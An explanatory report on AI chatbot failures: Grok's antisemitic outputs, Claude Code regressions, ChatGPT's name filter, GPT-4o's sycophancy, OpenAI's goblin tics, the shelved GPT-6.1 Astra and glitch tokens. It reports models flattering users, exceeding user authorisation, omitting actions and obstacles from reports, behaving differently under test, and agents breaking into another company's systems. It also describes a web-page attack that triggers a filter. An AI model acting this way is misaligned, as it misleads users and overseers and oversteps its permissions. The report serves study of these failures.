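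xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Critics blamed the published prompt or the training instead. Before the faulty update, xAI had added lines to the public prompt that instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* dates this instruction to 6 July at the latest, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, dates the change to Monday 7 July. xAI removed the line about political correctness late on 8 July, as *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* reports. The same article cites Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a fellow at the American Immigration Council, who suspected the line but noted that there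 had been other recent changes.

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a school for journalists, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds, but he also noted that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected an early release of the next model, Grok 4. She said in Click2Houston's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok gets an update* (2025) that a real fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt edits "Band-Aids".

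The timing favours xAI's account over the idea that the published line was enough by itself. The line was in place before the update on the night of 7 July, and the next morning Quiroz-Gutierrez reported complaints about a tilt to the right, such as calling the election of more Democrats "detrimental", rather than about praise for Hitler. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that xAI also gave Grok 4 a prompt that again allowed politically incorrect claims. The faults the company then reported in Grok 4 were different. A combined effect is still possible, since both sets of instructions were apparently in force on 8 July.

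There is also evidence that the model itself contributed to the problem. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes a post of 5 July, two days before the update, in which Grok said that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios and suggested a link to progressive ideology in films. The post was much milder than what followed, but if xAI's dates are correct, Grok could already produce antisemitic tropes without the retired instructions.

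xAI may well be right that the outbreak was "independent of the model" in the sense that no change to the model set it off. That does not mean the model played no part, because another model might have responded differently to the same instructions. A model's response to an instruction to match the tone of a thread also depends on what it learned in training about refusing hateful requests, and Grok's training was evidently too weak to override the instruction. Mahadevan's point about the training data is therefore compatible with xAI's timeline, but Ringer's suspicion of a new model contradicts it, and no evidence has emerged to support that suspicion.

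Musk's explanation is weaker than his company's. He wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* says that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting, and as far as Czopek's description shows, Grok introduced the meme itself in the Texas exchange. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Unprompted posts are evidence against the idea that user manipulation alone explains what happened, but they are weaker evidence against xAI's technical account, because the line about offending people could have affected replies even in a polite thread.

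Settling the matter would require running the same threads through the same model with only the old instructions, with only the published lines, with both and with neither. xAI could do this and says it ran such experiments on the old instructions, but it published only its conclusions. Outsiders can no longer infer the cause from the fix, because within about two days xAI had switched Grok off, removed the published line and launched Grok 4. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that xAI had also announced it would block hate speech before Grok posts.

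A New York Times test gives some idea of how well xAI could steer Grok through updates that were largely prompt edits. The newspaper asked Grok questions from an ideology survey and compared its answers over time. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by 11 July the updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right. Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, which was presumably not what Musk wanted.

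The July incident also affected what Grok later found on the web. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it had none, and sometimes returned the viral meme about "MechaHitler". The output of the first glitch became context for the second, even though xAI had deleted the instructions that caused the first. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the topic. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the official prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI explained that the model identified itself as an xAI model, so it searched for the company's or Musk's position to align itself with. xAI edited the prompt again, and Willison highlights a new line requiring Grok's responses to come from its own "independent analysis".

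### Three changes to Claude Code

xAI's accounts leave out most of the technical detail. Anthropic published a fuller one on 23 April 2026, after about a month of complaints about Claude Code. This is a coding tool rather than a chatbot in a social app, but the causes are unusually well documented, and a consumer chatbot with long conversations could suffer from similar faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. They also affected Claude Cowork, an assistant for office tasks, and the Agent SDK, a kit for building similar tools. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface noticed nothing.

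On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. The setting controls how long the model works through a problem before it answers, and at high effort it sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool had become less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and it reversed the change on 7 April. This was a deliberate, announced design choice rather than a glitch, although users could hardly have told the difference.

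The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude writes out its reasoning as it works, and Claude Code normally sends this reasoning back with each new request so that the model can use the reasons for its earlier decisions. Anthropic also keeps recently processed input in a cache, a temporary store, so that its servers don't have to process the whole conversation at every turn. The servers delete this input after a long pause and must then process the conversation from the beginning. Anthropic therefore decided to drop old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour, so that the servers would have less text to process and the session would resume faster and at lower cost.

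Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning once. Instead, after one long pause, it dropped everything but the latest block of reasoning at every turn until the session ended. Suppose a developer works with Claude on a login page, takes a 90-minute break after turn 3 and then continues. If each turn produces one block of reasoning, R1 for turn 1 and so on, the model gets the following:

| Turn | Earlier reasoning, as designed | Earlier reasoning, with the bug |
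|---|---|---|
| 2 | R1 | R1 |
| 3 | R1, R2 | R1, R2 |
| 4, after the break | R3 | R3 |
| 5 | R3, R4 | R4 |
| 6 | R3, R4, R5 | R5 |
| 7 | R3, R4, R5, R6 | R6 |

The table assumes that Claude Code never restores reasoning it has dropped. At turn 4, the bug makes no difference, so a tester who checks only the first request after a break finds nothing wrong. Suppose that in R4 the model chooses to store passwords in an older format because some customers still use old phones. The reason is still available at turn 5. At turn 6, the model can see the old format in the code but not the reason for it, so it may switch to a newer format and lock those customers out. If the developer then complains, the model may work out the same problem from scratch, which would make it look forgetful and repetitive.

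The software could also discard reasoning in the middle of a task. If the developer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, for instance to run a test, the software counted the message as a new turn and deleted the reasoning from the work in progress. Claude then continued the task without its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic believes the bug also caused some users to reach their usage limits sooner than expected. A cache saves work only on the opening text that a new request shares with a stored one. In the affected sessions, Claude Code kept removing earlier parts of the conversation, so its requests stopped matching the stored ones. The servers then had to process more text from scratch, although the change was meant to reduce computing work.

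Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the company's own daily use of Claude Code all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic calls sessions that resume after a long pause a corner case, an unusual situation that tests easily miss, but such sessions seem to be normal for some of the most active users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) says he had 11 of them open and estimates that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones.

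The third change was a prompt edit on 16 April, the day Anthropic released its model Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The new line limited Claude to 25 words between uses of tools and 100 words in final responses, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a decline. Its engineers later removed prompt lines one by one and ran a wider set of tests, and on one test they found a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. They withdrew the line on 20 April.

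Anthropic does not explain why a limit on length made the code worse. One plausible reason is that shorter notes leave the model less context. The company says the line harmed the code in combination with other prompt changes, which may be why the earlier tests missed the problem.

As with the server faults of 2025, the three changes overlapped, so they looked like a vague general decline. The size of their effect is uncertain. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). This figure cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 3%, which covers only the prompt line and a single test. Kennedy's team combined defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the caching bug, which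 probably did more harm in the sessions it affected.

As in 2025, some users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude on purpose to save computing power. The company told Nolan that computing power was a constraint across the industry, but again denied weakening Claude to save it. The caching bug supports the denial, because it wasted computing power. The lower reasoning effort is less conclusive, because it saved computing power, whatever the main motive.

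### Controls on prompt changes

The Grok and Claude incidents call for different safeguards. Someone got around a written rule to make the unauthorised edit of May 2025. A review could have stopped the edit, but only if the software had rejected any change that nobody else had approved.

Reviewing the prompt file would probably not have prevented the July incident, because the retired instructions came in through a code change. Publishing the prompt on GitHub didn't help either if, as it seems, the model also received other text. xAI says that it tests each new model extensively, both alone and connected to Grok's functions on X, with prompts in the style of different kinds of users. These tests can miss a later change to the code that assembles the context. To catch such a change, an operator has to record the complete text sent to the model, compare it with the approved version and repeat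 the tests whenever the two differ. Deleting the retired instructions would also have helped, because the code change could not then have restored them.

After July, xAI announced better monitoring and additional steps before each release, without giving details. In their letter of 21 July, the members of Congress asked which of the checks promised in May the company had put in place.

Under its new rules, Anthropic will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing what each line contributes. It has built tools that make changes easier to review, and will apply model-specific instructions only to the model they were written for. Changes that might make Claude less capable will go through a waiting period and a gradual release. These rules address the April failure quite directly, because the length limit had passed a narrower set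 of tests and affected an older model as well as the one it was meant for.

Patsakis and colleagues recommend similar habits for all operators, along with automatic checks for contradictory instructions and outdated references. In one long prompt for Claude Cowork, they counted 15 different model names and six web addresses, any of which could go out of date without an error message. Full testing takes time, so operators need a faster procedure for emergency prompt edits, ideally with the same tests afterwards.

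### When the filter is the fault

A filter can cause a glitch even if the model and its instructions are working well. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, ChatGPT began to answer the question "Who is David Mayer?", then deleted what it had written and displayed an error message. This suggests that a separate program was checking the text as the model produced it, because a model that was avoiding the name would more likely have refused politely or answered without using it.

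404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found the same behaviour for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy, which made the block sound deliberate. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and that it had fixed the fault. Mind Matters quotes a TechCrunch report that the flag came from internal privacy tools, but OpenAI would not say more about them. OpenAI's correction makes the "David Mayer" block a glitch under the definition used here, but the blocks on the other names may have been intentional.

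A filter that matches an exact name also matches everyone else who has it. Many people are called David Mayer, and a filter meant to protect one of them blocks questions about the others, as well as requests to correct a letter signed with that name. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, hard-coded filters also make attacks possible. For instance, someone could hide a blocked name in a web page so that the chatbot stops mid-reply if it repeats the name while summarising the page.

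Filters that score the meaning of a text avoid some of these errors but make others. At 4 billion replies a day, a filter that wrongly blocks one harmless reply in 100,000 blocks 40,000 a day. These errors are spread over so many topics that an operator may mistake the resulting complaints for isolated ones. By contrast, hardly anyone ran into the name filter by chance, but it failed repeatedly for those who typed the name, so users could easily reproduce the fault and show others. The error message gave no reason, and some Reddit users speculated about a connection with David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, though there was no evidence for one.

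## Model updates that change behaviour

An operator can remove a name from a filter's list or a line from a prompt without changing anything else, but it can't do this with a habit the model learned in training, because the habit depends on a great many weights at once. The supplier has to train the model further, return to an earlier version or add an instruction that counteracts the habit. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such habits: ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update within days, and a growing number of goblins in the models' metaphors, which did little harm but took months to explain.

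### How training forms a chatbot's manner

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, continues a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given "How long should I boil an egg?", it may continue with "And how long for two eggs?", because its training documents include lists of questions. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into a chatbot.

OpenAI describes two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the training software scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring replies more likely.

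The score combines several reward signals, each of which rates a different quality of the reply. One may rate whether it is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The relative weighting of the signals shapes the model's behaviour, but OpenAI has not published its formula. The simplest one that fits the description is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here R is the total reward for a reply, rᵢ is its score on signal i, and wᵢ is the share that the supplier gives to that signal. (These shares are settings of the training procedure, not the model's own weights.)

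Suppose a user writes, "I'm quitting my job tomorrow to sell hand-painted umbrellas. Good idea?" In reply A, the chatbot compliments the umbrellas but asks about savings and suggests trying a market stall first. In reply B, it calls the plan brilliant and urges the user to go ahead. The main signal, which rates whether a reply is correct and helpful, is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B (all scores here are invented). A new signal, which estimates how likely the user is to press thumbs-up, is 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B.

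| Share of main signal | Share of thumbs-up signal | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training makes the cautious reply (A) more likely when the thumbs-up signal's share is below 0.375, and the flattering reply (B) more likely when it is above. A modest change to this one setting can therefore reverse the direction of training.

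One such comparison barely changes the model. But over many thousands of prompts, the winning replies may have little in common except that they agree with the user. The model can then learn, without any instruction to flatter, to agree with users in general, including those who write about their medication or their suspicions of their family.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year. For each one, it tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated that model. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and more recent data, among other things. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement issued just after the rollback, that the update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective.

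One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had looked beneficial individually but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The umbrella example can show how this happens. Suppose one team adds the thumbs-up signal with a share of 0.3, and another adds a signal for matching the user's remembered tastes with a share of 0.15. A scores 0.5 on the taste signal and B scores 0.7. A still wins if only one signal is added, by 0.68 to 0.62 with thumbs-up or 0.755 to 0.53 with tastes. With both, the main signal's share falls to 0.55 and B wins by 0.65 to 0.635. OpenAI did not say whether its changes to memory and data affected the reward at all. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some conversations, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

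The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of test prompts before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, along with sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process.

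The small trial in which users had seemed to like the model was an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly assigned groups of live users. Their approval was weak evidence that the model was good for them, because the measurements included thumbs-up ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get that kind of approval.

The testers who had felt that something was slightly off were experienced model designers. They talk to each new model before launch, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". OpenAI launched the model despite their doubts and said a week later that this was "the wrong call".

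Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the version, known internally as "HH", too sycophantic, and that management approved it anyway because users came back more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation that gives a similar account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague, and employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. In both accounts, the company gave the A/B test more weight than its experts' concerns.

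OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. When another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These are individual reports, and OpenAI has not published how often such replies occurred.

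The company watched early usage and feedback for two days before concluding on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday 28 April. The rollback took around 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

The original system prompt may have been part of the problem. Georgetown Law cites a post by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, Sunday's edit to the prompt removed one cause as well as reducing the symptoms. OpenAI's longer account focuses on training and does not mention this message. The company still rolled the update back after editing the prompt, so it evidently did not consider the edit sufficient.

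Going back to the old model did not remove sycophancy from ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that one of the first signs of trouble came in March, a month before the update, when Altman and other leaders were getting puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with the chatbot. The Decoder adds that OpenAI restored the March version, which also had sycophancy problems. The rollback therefore undid the regression but left an older, milder form of the fault in place. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted by Georgetown Law, said that a full solution would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

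OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, it had already promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback.

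Willison compared the longer account to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the incident was a "personality bug". He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. He was also surprised that the company had apparently never used thumbs-up data this way before, despite collecting it for years. There is some doubt about this, since OpenAI mentioned such ratings in its first statement as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Georgetown Law was more sceptical of the reforms and noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification.

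### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI also promised in April 2025 to let users choose between several default personalities, because a single personality could not suit 500 million people. The Decoder reports that customisable personalities and a warmer tone returned to ChatGPT that October. The training for one option, called Nerdy, introduced a new fault.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI searched the chatbot's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's account of the investigation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), does not give the original rates, so "goblin" may still have been very rare. OpenAI saw no reason for alarm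 at the time.

OpenAI investigated again after the launch of GPT-5.4, when employees and users noticed a much larger increase in mentions of creatures such as goblins. Many of these mentions came in conversations with people who had selected the Nerdy personality. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in all others. If the models had picked up the habit from the internet, it would probably have spread more evenly.

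The personality's system prompt partly explained this. It described ChatGPT as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and required it to undercut pretension with playful language, but the parts OpenAI has published do not mention creatures. Mentions of goblins had also increased from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect that training was a cause.

To test this suspicion, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature replies higher, and did so in 76.2% of the audited datasets. For example, two replies might explain a slow Wi-Fi connection equally well, one by describing interference and the other by describing a little goblin blocking the connection. If the Nerdy signal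 scores the goblin reply slightly higher and all other signals score the two equally, training makes the model a little more likely to mention a goblin in future replies.

This still did not explain why a third of the goblin mentions appeared outside the Nerdy personality, because the reward applied only to replies written with the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy replies that mentioned goblins tripled from 2% to 6%, the share of other replies that did so might also have tripled, from 0.03% to 0.09%. All personalities use the same model weights, so an adjustment that makes a word more likely with one prompt can make it more likely with others.

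Reusing training data made the problem worse. OpenAI uses some of the replies a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A reply that earned a high reward partly because it mentioned a goblin can therefore become an example that a model learns to imitate. That model then mentions goblins more often, and some of those replies may also become examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

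The evidence that the Nerdy reward was the main source is fairly strong, because the concentration in one personality, the audit of the scores and the parallel rise during training all fit this explanation. It is less clear how much the reused data contributed. Measuring that would have required training the same model with and without the goblin examples, and OpenAI does not report such an experiment.

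OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.4. But this only removed a prompt from the context and did not change the weights or the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its fine-tuning data still contained the creatures. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

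For its later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out examples with creature words. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction against mentioning the creatures, which it calls a mitigation. The instruction did not change the model itself, so users who want the goblins back can delete it with a command that OpenAI published.

A rollback like the one in April 2025 would have made little sense here. The flattery had become much worse with one update, and OpenAI could return to the previous version. The goblins had increased gradually over several generations of models, without a sudden drop in any test score, so OpenAI would have had to give up months of improvements to remove them.

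### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

GPT-5.5 was an early chance for OpenAI to apply its promise of May 2025. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company chose to add an instruction instead of holding the model back. This hardly breaks the promise, since the goblins do little damage in a coding tool. But it means that a known fault in behaviour does not automatically block a launch, and that somebody at OpenAI decides which faults are serious enough to block one.

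A decision in March 2026 is only weak evidence that the promise has been kept. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI halted its "adult mode" indefinitely because it first wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect users. Concern about behaviour evidently played a part, but Newser describes the project as one of several "side quests" the company had shelved, so OpenAI may also have wanted to focus on its main products.

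The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). For example, an assistant asked to find a cheaper phone contract might cancel the old one without asking and then leave the cancellation out of its summary.

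The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which were not named in Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that works hard to get past obstacles may also get past limits that its user wanted it to respect. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression.

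So OpenAI did withhold a more capable model because of its behaviour, and its promise had explicitly named deception. But GPT-6.1 Astra had failed formal evaluations, whereas the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 had passed its tests and only worried some of the testers. OpenAI had also promised to block a launch in that second situation, and there is no public case of it doing so. The company was also under unusual pressure in September 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it had just paused some of its training, so it might have been more lenient at another time.

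The next release makes the standard harder to judge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, includes a test called "Blocker Deception", about obstacles that stop a model from completing its task. According to the card's summary, quoted by the AI blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

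This is close to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI evidently does not require a new model to match its predecessor on every measure of honesty. That doesn't prove that it lowered its standard, because GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders cannot compare the two without GPT-6.1 Astra's results, which the coverage of its cancellation does not include.

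OpenAI has since made its procedures more formal. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that could block the model before OpenAI used it internally. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its public release. It cites the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of this approach. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, software now flags signs of misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, and the company uses these flags to decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. In principle, a company could use such flags to catch a badly weighted reward before the model is finished.

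The same document lists tests for misleading users, exceeding permissions and violating the Model Spec. Sycophancy would come under the last of these, but the list does not name it separately and mostly concerns assistants that carry out tasks. A model may also recognise such tests and behave differently during them. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found in one study that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so tests can understate how well a model behaves. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

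*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, and will publish a report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors will have access to training data and intermediate versions of models, which nobody outside the company had when Georgetown Law asked what OpenAI had changed after the flattery incident. However, Apollo's review will not cover whether the reward signals again favour replies that merely please the user.

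## Failures that no recent change caused

In April 2025, OpenAI could undo most of GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the model's previous version. Some faults can't be fixed this way, because the model has had them since its release and earlier models often had them too. They appear only when someone types a particular string, asks a particular question or keeps a conversation going for hours.

Complaints about such a fault can still jump overnight. If a screenshot goes viral, thousands of people try the same prompt the next day, although the software hasn't changed since the week before. An engineer who looks for the cause among recent changes will find only changes that happened to coincide with the jump in complaints.

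### Tokens the model has hardly seen

The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Suppliers usually build it separately from the model, using a smaller collection of text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. If "low" and "lower" are frequent, "l" and "o" might merge into "lo", and then "lo" and "w" into "low". The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a planned size, often between 32,000 and 262,000 tokens.

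A chatbot can fail on a string that was common in the text used to build its tokenizer but almost absent from the text used to train the model. The string gets its own token, but the model has little chance to learn what it means. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. In many models, the input embedding of a token that never appears in training stays near its starting values or shrinks towards zero. A user who types the string may therefore get a reply that has nothing to do with the question.

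The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front. Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) that it was one of a set of strings that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave bizarrely. Some replies insulted Watkins, and many of the strings produced varying replies at temperature zero, where the reply should always be the same. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), explains that they found the strings by accident. They were grouping tokens by the similarity of their embeddings and noticed odd ones near the centre of the whole vocabulary. By 14 February 2023 the problem seemed to be fixed in ChatGPT, but GPT-3 models on OpenAI's test site for developers still reacted strangely to the strings.

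Readers who commented on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per post. One member, davidjl123, had posted 163,477 times. GPT-4 later turned " davidjl" into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when asked to repeat it, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. Commenters suspected that the names were frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer and that OpenAI then filtered the near-empty posts out of the model's training text. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without access to both sets of text.

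Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, replaced lucky finds with a method. For models with separate input and output embeddings, they looked for input embeddings close to zero. For models that use the same embeddings for both, they averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused and measured how far each token's embedding pointed away from that average:

dᵢ = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (|eᵢ| |u|)

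Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i and u is the average. A token with a distance near 0 is suspect. They then tested the most suspicious 2% with prompts that almost force a model to repeat a string, and confirmed a token if the model gave it a probability below 1%. For one model, OLMo, they also tested the entire vocabulary and found 191 such tokens, 175 of which the quick method had already found.

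*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* applies the idea to an OpenAI model. A commenter on the article objected that many factors affect the size of an embedding. This is a good reason not to rely on size alone, but the repetition test largely addresses the objection.

Comparing models that share a tokenizer gives good evidence that glitch tokens are more common when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed glitch tokens among 993 suspects. OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 178. In most models, Land and Bartolo confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as glitch tokens. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models.

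More recent models still have the problem. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, give the example of "fortawesome". When the string contained a space, the model correctly described an icon library, but without the space it described a game about building forts. They estimate a much higher rate of faulty tokens, 12% to 20% of the vocabulary in ten open models, because they treat a token as faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed on 17% of tokens and the 70-billion version on 12%, although both have the same vocabulary, so the results evidently depend on a model's general skill as well as on rare tokens.

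An operator could reject messages that contain a known bad token, but this would stop users from mentioning their own username if it contained one. Changing the tokenizer can make the problem worse. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merges that produced faulty tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, they repaired 41% of those tokens but broke 6% of the normal ones, and the share of faulty tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. The normal tokens broke because some merges are also steps towards longer words. Without "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure".

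GlitchPatch avoids this by leaving the tokenizer alone. Before deployment, it searches for other ways to spell each faulty token with healthy ones, tests the most promising and stores the best. When the faulty token appears in a message, the software replaces it with the stored sequence, which stands for the same text. The average repair rate was 85%, no normal token got worse, and the delay grew by less than 0.1%. *GlitchProber* (2024), which instead adjusts the model's internal values while it runs, repaired only 25% in the same comparison. However, GlitchPatch's own developers made the comparison, and accuracy on tasks such as copying a string or answering a question about it rose only from 45% to 68%. The supplier also has to rebuild the list of replacements whenever the model's weights change.

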